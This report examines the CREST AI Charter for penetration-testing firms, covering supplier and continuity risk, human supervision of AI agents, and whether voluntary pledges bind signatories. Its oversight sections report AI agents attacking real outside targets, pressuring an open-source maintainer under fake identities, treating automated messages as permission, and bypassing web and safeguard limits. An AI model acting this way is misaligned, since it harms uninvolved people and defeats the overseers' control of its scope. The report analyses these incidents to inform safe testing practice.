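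The provider could show compliance by planting harmless instructions on a practice site and recording what the tool does with them. It should also keep a set of old tests with known answers and rerun them whenever it changes the model. This would have been difficult on 10 June, the day after Fable 5's release. A careful provider might have finished the hospital's test on Opus 4.8 and tried the new model in its own laboratory first.

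CREST did not qualify this principle with "where relevant" or "where practical", but a firm still has to decide what counts as reliable. A tool that misses one in ten serious flaws may be excellent as a second check of the portal but unacceptable as the only one.

### 8. Supply chain assurance

A firm identifies the outside AI products and companies that are material to its work and assesses their security, compliance, resilience and operational risks. If they could materially affect the service, the client's data or its commitments, the firm applies "appropriate" supplier controls and tells the client about relevant dependencies.

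The hospital's provider depends on Anthropic. If the testers reach Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service, the stored prompts stay in Amazon's environment instead of going to Anthropic. An American hospital would have to check even more carefully, because Anthropic's arrangement for health data under US law covers eligible features of its direct service, but not its programming tool, Claude Code, or the version of its platform on Amazon's cloud. A provider that writes only "we use Claude" in its supplier list therefore leaves out where prompts are stored and whether the health-data arrangement applies.

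Some risks are outside a security firm's control. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath list training-data poisoning as a threat to testing agents, but a firm that rents a model can't inspect how the developer trained it. The firm can still ask the developer about the training and test the model's behaviour.

The provider also decides which suppliers are "material". Anthropic clearly is. A service that transcribes the planning meeting contributes almost nothing to the test, but it would record the hospital's staff discussing the systems that worry them most. The provider could leave that service off the list if "material" depends on what a supplier contributes to the test, but not if it depends on the data the supplier handles.

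Supplier terms change, so a single assessment goes out of date. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a new option, due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud systems they control. Until then, some eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero data retention for their own internal applications. A provider that assessed Anthropic in May would have needed to reassess it in June and again in the autumn.

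The supply can also stop. A provider assessing Anthropic in early June might have considered hackers and technical faults but not a government order. On Friday 12 June, the day CREST announced the charter, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, or 10:21 p.m. in England. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

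Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported the return in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Bove (2026) wrote in Fortune that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed it, and put the interruption at two weeks, although it was closer to three.

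### 9. Resilience and business continuity

On Monday 15 June, the hospital's testers start the second week of a two-week test and find that the model they were using on Friday is no longer available. Under the ninth principle, their firm should already have identified that it depended on the model and assessed what would happen if the model failed. The firm should also maintain "proportionate fallback or degraded operating arrangements where practical" and be open with clients about how a disruption may affect the work.

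The fallback is easy in this case because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models. The testers can go back to Opus 4.8, which they know from the week before. They tell the hospital about the change, repeat any unfinished analysis and record which model produced what. They could not have waited for Fable 5, because it was unavailable for twelve working days in England and the test ended after five of them.

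A total loss of Anthropic's service would have been harder to handle. The provider might have planned to switch to another American company's newest model, but Sobhan reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so two suppliers in the same country can fail for the same reason. The provider would be safer from a government order if it had a weaker model on its own computers, or testers who could still do the whole job by hand. Manual testing takes longer, so the provider and the hospital would have to choose between extra days and a smaller test.

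Fable 5 also came back slightly different. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Anthropic blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also designed its filters to catch some legitimate security work, such as searching for vulnerabilities. If the provider retested the portal with Fable 5 in July, two different models might answer its requests, and the log would need to record which model answered each one. A continuity plan that only checks whether the model is online would miss this.

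The qualifiers in this principle give firms a lot of leeway. A small provider could decide that no fallback was practical, stop work when the model became unavailable, tell the hospital promptly and still argue that it had complied. CovertSwarm promises its customers more: "If an AI dependency fails, engagements continue." Computer Weekly's summary of CREST's principle mentions that firms identify dependencies and assess the impact, but leaves out the fallback. The best evidence would be a rehearsal in which a provider switched the model off for a morning and recorded what its testers couldn't do.

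### What the principles leave out

The CREST AI Charter contains no measurable thresholds, such as a minimum share of findings that a person must check, a maximum time for storing prompts or a limit on how long a client may wait for a fallback. The only date given is when CREST last updated the page, so a new signatory has no deadline for putting the principles into practice.

James Dale of CovertSwarm nevertheless told customers that the principles give "a specific, testable answer" to questions about AI. That description fits CovertSwarm's own version better than the principles themselves. A customer could catch the company breaking its promise not to train models on client data, but would find it much harder to show that a firm's controls were not "proportionate".

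Incident reporting is also missing from the principles. If planted text in a patient's message caused the tool to send a letter to a stranger, the hospital would want to know that day. The provider commits to explaining in advance how it secures the data and how a disruption may affect the service, but none of the 24 sentences commits it to reporting afterwards that its AI leaked something or went outside the scope. Nor does the provider promise to warn CREST or other firms that use the same tool. Contracts and laws may require some of these disclosures.

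The principles also don't settle who pays if the tool damages patients' records, and they don't give clients a right to refuse AI. The provider tells the hospital about the model but doesn't promise to test without one if the hospital objects.

Some of these gaps are reasonable in a short text that covers so many kinds of firm. A reporting deadline that suits a leak of medical records might be far too strict for a misspelt summary. On 28 July, CREST opened assessment against more detailed requirements, which are tied to its complaints and discipline process. A client whose provider has only signed the charter can put the missing terms in the contract. The hospital could require the provider to report any AI incident within 24 hours, get written consent before changing models, keep its logs for a year and accept liability for damage its tools cause.

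## Can a human tester keep control of AI during a test?

Competent people can supervise an AI agent during a penetration test, as the charter's fourth principle calls for, but they can't check every action if the agent works fast. One tester can follow an agent that acts every few minutes. If it acts every few seconds, or if several agents work at once, the tester has to choose which actions to check and rely on technical limits for the rest. Those limits need to be strong, because capable agents went outside their authorised targets in several tests reported in 2026.

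### Three ways to supervise an agent

Suppose the provider testing the hospital's patient portal lets an agent send commands to it. In theory, the safest arrangement is for a tester to read each command and accept or refuse it before the agent sends it. However, a tester who has accepted 300 sensible commands in a row will probably read the next one less carefully, and the log won't show the difference.

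A tester could instead watch the agent and stop it if something looks wrong. The test goes faster because the agent no longer waits, but the tester has to notice trouble in time. If the agent runs a command every ten seconds and the tester needs half a minute to see that it has strayed into the prescribing system, the agent will have run three more commands there. A single command can do damage, for example by deleting a day's appointments.

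The provider could also let the agent run alone within technical limits. Besides the firewall rule that keeps it to the portal's addresses, its account could lack permission to delete records, and a monitoring program could shut it down if the portal slowed. These limits work at any hour and however fast the agent acts, but they don't prevent unwise actions that are permitted. An agent that tried common passwords on every doctor's account could lock out the whole cardiology department while staying within the test's scope.

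The fourth principle's wording allows all three arrangements, although an agent that works overnight while its supervisor sleeps is overseen only in a loose sense. Annex B of CREST's testing standard adds limits on AI autonomy for firms seeking the accreditation.

### What approval costs in time

Suppose the agent needs 1,200 commands to examine the portal and spends ten seconds on each. A tester needs 50 seconds to read a proposed command, think about it and approve it.

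| Arrangement | Agent's time | Tester's approval time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 3 h 20 min | none | 3 h 20 min |
| Tester approves every command | 3 h 20 min | 16 h 40 min | 20 h |
| Tester approves every command, agent ten times faster | 20 min | 16 h 40 min | 17 h |
| Tester approves one command in 20 | 3 h 20 min | 50 min | 4 h 10 min |

If the test started at nine on Monday morning, the agent alone would finish soon after noon. If a tester had to approve every command, the test would finish at one o'clock on Wednesday, assuming the tester worked from nine to five without lunch. Making the agent ten times faster would save only three hours, because the tester's reading takes up most of the time. If the provider ran eight of the original agents at once, it would need 40 testers to approve their commands without delay.

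Approving only the risky commands is the best trade-off in the table, but someone has to decide in advance which commands are risky. Software can easily hold back any command that changes a record, though it is harder to predict which ordinary scan will overload an old server.

Waiting for approval can also spoil the result of a threat-led penetration test, which often measures how quickly the client's defenders notice and stop an intruder. Pogorelec reports that CREST found approval procedures can delay a simulated attack and so affect the test's findings about detection and response. For example, a real attacker might need 20 minutes to get from an employee's laptop to a bank's payroll server, while the bank's security team needs 30 minutes to disconnect the laptop, so the attack would succeed. If the testers pause for 15 approvals of two minutes each, their simulated attack takes 50 minutes.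 The security team then stops it with 20 minutes to spare, and the bank wrongly concludes that it is safe.

CREST recommends that testers document such changes to a test's conditions and consider how they affect its conclusions. For example, the testers could subtract the 30 minutes of waiting from their timeline. That would be only a partial correction, since the defenders might have behaved differently against a faster intruder.

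### What threat-led testers allow now

The finding about delays comes from *AI and the Future of Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, a November 2026 CREST study focused on financial services. CREST surveyed 26 providers and held two roundtables with security professionals and institutional stakeholders. The providers came from ten countries, according to 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The table gives the main percentages and the number of providers each would represent if all 26 answered.

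| Finding | Share | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in threat-led testing beyond experiments | 81% | 21 |
| Expect AI to support at least 40% of their threat-led tasks within a year | 65% | 17 |
| Say that sending client data to outside AI services needs the client's explicit approval | 92% | 24 |
| Say that autonomous testing actions need the client's explicit approval | 62% | 16 |
| Call validating AI output a core skill for the coming year | 92% | 24 |
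| Expect to need more testers with AI skills | 88% | 23 |
| Expect AI requirements in future contracts | 85% | 22 |
| Expect clients to ask about AI use within a year | 81% | 21 |

These providers use AI widely but give it little autonomy. Eleven providers of regulated threat-led tests told CREST who may carry out an attack, and none lets AI do so autonomously, though one commercial provider does. 商傳媒's headline wrongly claims that no provider allows this, although its article limits the claim to regulated ones.

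The group of 11 is small enough that, if one in five regulated providers allowed autonomous testing, a random sample of that size would still include none of them about one time in twelve. But the result is unsurprising for firms that attack banks' live systems, where an unexplained crash could anger the client and bring in the regulator.

More providers want explicit approval for sending data to an AI company than for letting AI attack by itself, which looks odd. CREST asked which uses most clearly need approval, and a provider that never lets AI act alone may have seen no reason to choose that answer. Others may think the client already approved the attack by agreeing the scope. That would be a weak excuse, because a list of permitted targets doesn't tell the client that software will choose how to attack them.

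According to Pogorelec, 68% of providers placed scope and operational control among their top three delivery risks, and the same share named client data and confidentiality. CREST suggests containing unexpected AI behaviour with network restrictions, access permissions, monitoring and conditions for stopping the test. Providers also need records of what the AI did and when a person intervened.

Supervising AI in these tests means judging whether an attack is realistic and justified, as well as preventing accidents. Of the providers that use AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% said it made the imitation more accurate and realistic. But a biased model could give every attacker the same generic habits, so a bank that paid for an imitation of one criminal gang might get a mix of many. A tester needs to know the gang well enough to reject a technique it would never use. CREST's chief executive,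 Nick Benson, told the press that a realistic-looking attack doesn't necessarily reflect a real threat or provide credible assurance. AI can also clone a voice to test whether staff check a caller's identity, and somebody has to decide whether deceiving a particular employee is justified.

### AI agents against human testers

The case for close supervision would be weaker if AI agents were as reliable as the people supervising them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents with human testers on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses for up to ten hours, and ran several AI agents on the same network. They scored each finding for its technical difficulty and the damage an attacker could do with it.

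The researchers also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce the agents' findings. The researchers ran one version on a mix of models and another on OpenAI's GPT-5 alone. The table compares both versions with the best professional, the average professional and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Tester | Place out of 15 | Findings | Valid findings | Cost per hour |
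|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | 13 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 11 | 9 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7th | 11 | 6 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11th | 7 | 4 | – |
| Average professional | – | 7.1 | 6.9 | about $60 |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost about as much as a human tester, while the $18-an-hour version came seventh. The study's abstract mentions both the second place and the $18 price, so a hurried reader could think they belong to the same version. The human rate of $60 an hour is based on the average salary of an American penetration tester, so a client would pay more. The ARTEMIS prices also leave out supervision, although a member of the research team watched every agent throughout. If a professional had done this at $60 an hour, the cheaper version would have cost $78 an hour.

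ARTEMIS was also much more likely to be wrong. The professionals submitted two invalid findings out of 71, while the two versions of ARTEMIS submitted seven out of 22. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server had returned "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a screen would have seen at once.

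The agents and the professionals missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load it. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each one at least once. A tester who suggests where to look could therefore improve an agent's work as well as restrain it.

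None of the agents left the scope. The researchers could stop one by ending its process, shutting down its computer or cutting its connection, and the university's IT staff also watched the network. This is good evidence that watching can work, although ARTEMIS ran only about three agents at a time on average and never more than eight. The conditions were also forgiving, since the IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Real tests usually last one or two weeks, and 15 competitors are too few for a firm ranking.

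Agents have improved a great deal since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had strengthened the defences of the simulated network Zero Energy and had planted no route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in without human help, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. One model succeeded on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, and the National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

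AI systems have also become very good at finding flaws in software. CERT-EU cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which seven teams' systems took four hours to find 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Another autonomous system, AISLE, found all 12 vulnerabilities announced in January 2026 by the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program.

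These results leave little doubt that agents can do much of the technical work alone. They are less informative about supervision, because breaking into a simulated network doesn't show how many false findings an agent would put in a client's report.

### When agents went outside their targets

The best evidence about agents with too little supervision comes from AI developers and government evaluators. None of the incidents below happened during a charter signatory's work for a client. In the most serious ones, the testers had switched off safeguards that released models normally have.

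AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet against people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

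In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided only because someone was alert.

AISI could stop its agents quickly but was slow to notice that it needed to. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and staff discovered them on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. They then shut down every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, so staff had no reason to intervene sooner.

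AISI's set-up contributed to the problem, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. A penetration tester would normally give an agent a clear scope, which ought to help, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where its instructions were sufficient to solve the task properly.

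A later experiment suggests that clearer instructions help only partly. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's model in a simulation where it could do no real damage. The model attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It still did so, but less often, when the researchers ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as authorisation. A provider that relies on human approval should therefore enforce it with separate software that only a tester can unlock, because the agent may be wrong about whether anyone has agreed.

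The model may have realised that it was in a simulation, which the researchers think could explain some of its behaviour. AISI examined the same possibility for Mythos 5 in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) thinks this matters beyond its own tests because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. A tester watching an agent should judge it by its commands, because its explanation may be reassuring but wrong.

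On 9 October, Anthropic reported a series of milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits on their web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

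Technical limits can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and discovered the fourth, from January, only in August. Before a test begins, a firm could catch this kind of mistake in a few minutes by trying to reach a forbidden address from the agent's computer.

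The rates in these experiments are a poor guide to client work because the evaluators chose hard challenges, removed safeguards and gave the agents freedom to show their capabilities. But penetration testers also set hard challenges, and they have a reason to prefer models with fewer safeguards, since ordinary safeguards can block legitimate work.

### Should a person have to approve an AI's attacks?

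Many testing firms want people to stay in charge. Writing for CREST, Jones (2026), in *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing*, described the trade as "human-led and AI-supported" for now, because doubts about assurance were holding back further use. Packetlabs argues that firms shouldn't race to automate as much of a test as possible, and reports that 95% of its own testing is manual. Peapell (2026), in *Human-led, AI-assisted testing*, says AI won't replace penetration testers "yet". None of them asks for a person to approve every command. The regulated providers that forbid autonomous attacks come closest to requiring this.

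Firms that sell skilled people's time have an obvious interest in this view, but the argument for it is good. Whoever decides to try a risky exploit on the hospital's portal must be able to explain the decision afterwards, and an AI agent can't be disciplined or lose a professional certificate.

The opposing argument is that attackers already use AI and won't wait for approval. Lin and colleagues call testing by people expensive and "impossible to do continuously". If a company hires testers every June, they won't test software installed in July until the following June. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a course on testing AI systems, promotes a paper on how AI turns penetration testing from occasional to continuous. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, argues that purely manual tests increasingly understate the threat because they run at human speed.

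The advocates of speed also have a stake in the debate. Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS, although they released it for free, and OpenAI helped fund their work. Security Arsenal stops short of defending full autonomy. It lists uncontrolled actions by agents without human checks among the concrete risks to clients, and prefers accredited providers for that reason.

The two camps are often talking about different parts of a test. Speed matters most in the search for weaknesses, and an agent can read a copy of a client's code all night without endangering anything. A tester's approval matters most for exploits on a live system, which usually take far fewer commands than searching. A provider could let agents search without approval and require a tester's consent for each exploit. In the invented example, approving one command in 20 added only 50 minutes.

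That compromise doesn't work for a threat-led test if the client wants to know whether its defenders can stop an attack at machine speed. The testers could run the attack on a replica of the network, where a crash would do no harm, but a replica may lack the forgotten account or odd setting that would let a real attacker in. Alternatively, they could let an agent move freely between a few named live machines, with a firewall around them and a tester ready to cut the connection. CREST has promised additional requirements for AI in threat-led penetration testing. Until those are available, the client should choose between these options before the test starts, because it will suffer if a server crashes or a slow test gives it false confidence.

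## What does signing oblige a firm to do, and do such pledges work?

A firm that signs the CREST AI Charter agrees to publicly support its nine principles, but CREST lists no duty to comply with them. In England, a client probably can't enforce the principles on the basis of the signature alone. A firm can still bind itself through its contracts and advertisements, and CREST's members have separate duties under its code of conduct. Research on earlier pledges suggests that companies keep such promises unevenly when nobody checks.

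### What signatories agree to

Under CREST's terms, signatories "publicly support" the principles by recognising them as "a practical foundation for responsible AI use in cybersecurity" and helping to shape trusted AI-enabled services. A firm can do both without changing how it works. The provider testing the hospital's portal could sincerely believe in fallback arrangements, have none of its own, and still be doing what it agreed to do.

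CREST's web pages for signatories mention no fee, audit, reporting duty or deadline, and no grounds for removing a firm. CREST could presumably take a firm off its own list, but a client can't tell what would lead it to do so. By contrast, organisations that join CREST's separate Community Supporter scheme sign a declaration in which CREST (2023) reserves the right to suspend or exclude them for breaching any of its terms.

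Community signatories, the organisations that sign the charter through the later route, must name a representative with authority to sign, agree to appear on a public list, show a legitimate interest in the field and confirm their commitment to the principles. CREST explains "commitment" with the same phrase about a practical foundation that it uses for "support", although "commitment" sounds stronger. The condition about authority is useful to clients because it should stop employees from signing without their directors' knowledge.

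The principles contain sentences such as "We inform clients of relevant AI use", which are better read as a description of how a responsible provider behaves than as firm promises by every signatory. Signatories endorse that description without certifying that they already match it. "We" can't mean every signatory, because a university department can sign the charter and may have no clients to inform.

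Press reports often missed this distinction. Poireault wrote that the charter "mandates" oversight by qualified people and that firms "are required" to protect prompts and outputs. Lagonsin (2026), in *NCC Group backs CREST AI Charter for cyber security*, wrote more cautiously that signatories "are expected to" define and control their AI use, but also described the first principle as "requiring" them to assess its effects. Computer Weekly was closest to CREST's terms, saying the charter commits signatories to "supporting responsible AI adoption". A client who had read only the stronger versions could reasonably think a signatory would face consequences for ignoring the principles.

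### Could a client enforce the principles?

English courts distinguish between a company's promise about the future and its statement of what it does now. A well-known example is Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation, which concerned a letter of comfort. Such a letter reassures a lender about another company's debts, usually without guaranteeing them. *Reflections on Letters of Comfort* (1991) examines the case in detail.

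The bank Kleinwort Benson lent money to a subsidiary of the Malaysian company. The parent refused to guarantee the loan, but wrote that it was "our policy" to ensure that the subsidiary could always meet its liabilities to the bank. The tin market then collapsed and the subsidiary couldn't pay. A High Court judge ruled that the parent's statement was binding, because courts presume that business documents are. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 1989, holding that the parent had described its policy at the time and had not promised to keep it.

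The ninth principle includes the statement "We maintain proportionate fallback or degraded operating arrangements", which has much the same form as "it is our policy". The charter is also a weaker basis for a claim than the letter, because the Malaysian company wrote to one bank about one loan, whereas a signatory makes a general statement to the public. An English court would therefore probably not treat the signature alone as a promise to a particular client. Courts elsewhere might be more willing to do so. In December 1989, in a case about a company that had written "it is our practice", an Australian judge declined to follow the English decision.

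Clearer wording can make a pledge binding. In an earlier English case, Chemco Leasing v Rediffusion, the owner of an electronics manufacturer wrote that it would "undertake" to take over the manufacturer's debts if it sold the business to someone the lender found unacceptable. The courts held that this was binding, but the lender still lost because it didn't object to the November 1981 sale until the following August.

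A client who writes the principles into a contract should therefore word them as things the provider "will" do, with dates, and object promptly if the provider breaks one.

A client that entered a contract because of a provider's false statement about present facts may still be able to claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. "We don't let anyone train models on client data" is a statement of fact that could support a claim if it were false. "We support the CREST AI Principles" is also a statement of fact, but it would be hard to prove false.

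### When advertising the signature breaks the law

Advertising law applies to what a firm says about its signature. *The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008* ban advertising in the UK that is likely to deceive business customers and affect their economic behaviour, or to injure a competitor by deceiving customers. The relevant information includes how a firm provides its service, the results of checks on that service, and the firm's qualifications and distinctions. The regulations define "advertising" as any representation that a business makes to promote its products, so a blog post about signing the charter could easily count.

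Suppose a provider tells a retailer, "As a CREST AI Charter signatory, we have a person check every finding." If nobody checks the findings and the claim helps win the job, the provider may have broken the law, even though it did sign the charter. It would also be misleading for the provider to say "CREST has approved our AI" just because it signed. Saying "We have signed the CREST AI Charter" would be true and much harder to challenge.

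Business Companion, a guide to British trading law, explains that the regulations include criminal offences and require public authorities to enforce the rules. This is a serious deterrent to outright lies but less help against exaggerated claims about oversight, because the authorities would first need to find out how the provider really works.

Consumer law has a more precise test for promises in codes of conduct. It doesn't cover a bank or retailer buying a penetration test, but it helps show which principles are firm enough to hold anyone to. Under *Consumer rights and disputes*, a part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can be misleading for a trader to break a code while claiming to comply with it. This applies only if the broken requirement leaves the trader no discretion and somebody can verify compliance. The EU's similar rule, in *Directive 2005/29/EC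 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), requires the commitment to be firm and verifiable, "not aspirational".

The table applies the British test to four commitments in CREST's principles.

| Commitment | Discretion left to the firm | Could someone verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell clients whether their data may be used to train models | None | Yes, from the notice to the client |
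| Use and store client data only as agreed | None | Mostly, from logs and account settings |
| Have suitably competent people oversee AI | Who counts as "suitably competent" | Only after agreeing on a standard |
| Maintain a fallback | What is "proportionate" and "practical" | Only after agreeing on both words |

The two commitments about data do well on this test, but most of the others would fail because they leave too much to the signatory's discretion. Even the two data commitments might fall outside the rule, because the UK government's guidance *Unfair commercial practices* defines a code of conduct as rules for traders who "choose to be bound". Charter signatories choose to support the principles, which is a weaker commitment.

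### What CREST members have already promised

CREST's members sign a code of conduct every year that is stronger than the charter. CREST's *Company Complaints Handing Process* describes the code as "binding and enforceable". The *Code of Conduct* (2024) came out almost two years before the charter and has no clause about AI, but several of its general clauses apply to AI.

One clause forbids a firm to disclose information about a client, or the results of a job, to any third party without the client's specific approval, unless a legal or regulatory duty or the owner of a testing scheme requires it. An AI company is a third party, so a tester who pastes a client's scan results into a commercial chatbot without asking could put the firm in breach, whether or not it has signed the charter. Read strictly, this clause is tougher than the charter's principle on data, because it requires the client's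 specific approval, not just that the client be informed.

Another clause forbids members to misrepresent or withhold information about how well their tools perform, or to exploit a client's lack of knowledge.

A provider that called its AI tool reliable while hiding a string of invented findings would be taking a risk. However, this clause covers only CREST assignments, which broadly means accredited services whose contract mentions CREST. A client who wants the clause's protection therefore needs a contract that mentions CREST.

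The code covers only CREST members and companies in its Pathway scheme, which is for those working towards membership. A software company that signs the charter as a community signatory may therefore have promised CREST only its support for the principles. CREST accepts no liability for members' work. It can suspend or expel a member that breaks the code, but a client who wants compensation has to seek it from the provider.

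### The case for self-regulation

CREST told Poireault that its self-regulation aims at "enabling a functioning, successful market". Its chief executive, Nick Benson, expects a "snowball effect" in which other organisations, governments and providers adopt the same principles. This could happen without enforcement. If enough firms sign, clients may start asking the others why they haven't signed, and large buyers may copy the principles into their tenders.

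Benson would also like regulators to refer firms to the principles, and would like countries to align their standards with CREST's. A provider with clients in London, Dubai and Singapore could then keep one set of records about its AI use instead of three, which would save money for the provider and perhaps its clients.

Speed is the best argument for this approach. CREST went from the Abu Dhabi roundtable to a finished text in about three months, while AI tools were changing every few weeks. Eoin Keary, the founder of the security firm Edgescan, argues that the industry needs strong guardrails now, before AI is so widespread that changing course becomes difficult. Practitioners also know about dangers a legislator might miss, such as a testing tool reading a hostile web page.

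Asking for little at the start has advantages too. Far fewer firms could have joined in June if CREST had required an audit first. Clients can also use the principles as a list of questions for any provider, including one that hasn't signed. CovertSwarm recommends this, saying such questions belong in "every serious procurement conversation" about AI in security testing.

Benson called it "absolutely critical" to follow the principles quickly with independently assessable standards. The charter makes more sense as a first step towards such standards than as a substitute for them.

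Wider adoption could also spread the principles' weaknesses. If a government copied the text as it stands, it would copy qualifiers such as "proportionate" and "where practical". An industry that hopes to make regulation less necessary also has a reason to write rules it can easily follow.

### The case that signing is cheap

A client can learn something about a firm from its signature only if signing is harder for careless firms than for careful ones. Signing the charter takes about the same effort for both: some of a director's time and perhaps a post on the company website. A careless firm may even gain more from signing, because it has less other evidence to show a worried client.

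Signing is useful in marketing. Edgescan told customers that it was one of around 60 organisations that had signed at launch. It called the charter an "independent standard", although the principles came partly from CREST's own members and Edgescan is CREST-certified. It also advertised "near-zero false positives" and ended by inviting readers to request a demo. The company said that extending its existing standards to AI was "not a stretch", so signing probably didn't change much for its customers.

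Marketing a pledge can still do some good, because clients can quote the promise back to the firm and a competitor may be watching for false claims. CovertSwarm published firmer versions of some principles, so its customers have more to rely on than those of a firm that only displays the charter's logo.

Before signing the charter, NCC Group made similar points about a voluntary pledge by AI developers. In *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development*, it observed that the main commitments matched what most of those developers already did. It expected the pledge to help them keep customers' confidence, but doubted that it would affect regulation much, since the EU would go ahead with its AI Act anyway. All of this could apply to the charter. NCC Group also saw some value in the developers' pledge as a public statement of intent.

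CREST's members may hesitate to voice such doubts publicly, because CREST's code of conduct bars them from publishing anything "derogatory to CREST" and CREST decides what counts as disparagement. It might accept polite criticism of the charter, but a cautious firm may not want to risk it. The lack of public complaints from members is therefore weak evidence that they think the charter works.

### How earlier pledges turned out

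The closest precedent in AI is a set of eight voluntary commitments that leading developers began making to the White House in 2023. They included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed they had kept these commitments.

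OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A zero in this study means that the public had no evidence that the company had kept its word. It doesn't prove that the company had poor security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. Clients of charter signatories face a similar lack of evidence, since penetration tests are confidential and a provider can't publish its logs. The study also didn't compare these companies with similar ones that made no commitments, so it can't show how much the pledge changed.

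King and Lenox (2000) made such a comparison in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The industry's trade association adopted the programme after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution, but at the time of the study they faced no outside audits or explicit penalties.

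King and Lenox used the toxic-release reports that American factories had to file with the government to compare each factory's pollution with what they would expect for its size and type of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members of the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

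This is a serious warning for the charter, though the two cases differ. Firms had to join Responsible Care to belong to the trade association, whereas CREST's members can decline to sign the charter, so the two schemes may have attracted different kinds of firm. A security provider's clients can also demand to see its records, which people living near a chemical factory could not easily do. But King and Lenox could measure pollution because the law required factories to report it. Nobody publishes a register of the mistakes AI makes in penetration tests, so a gap between signatories and other firms could go unnoticed for years.

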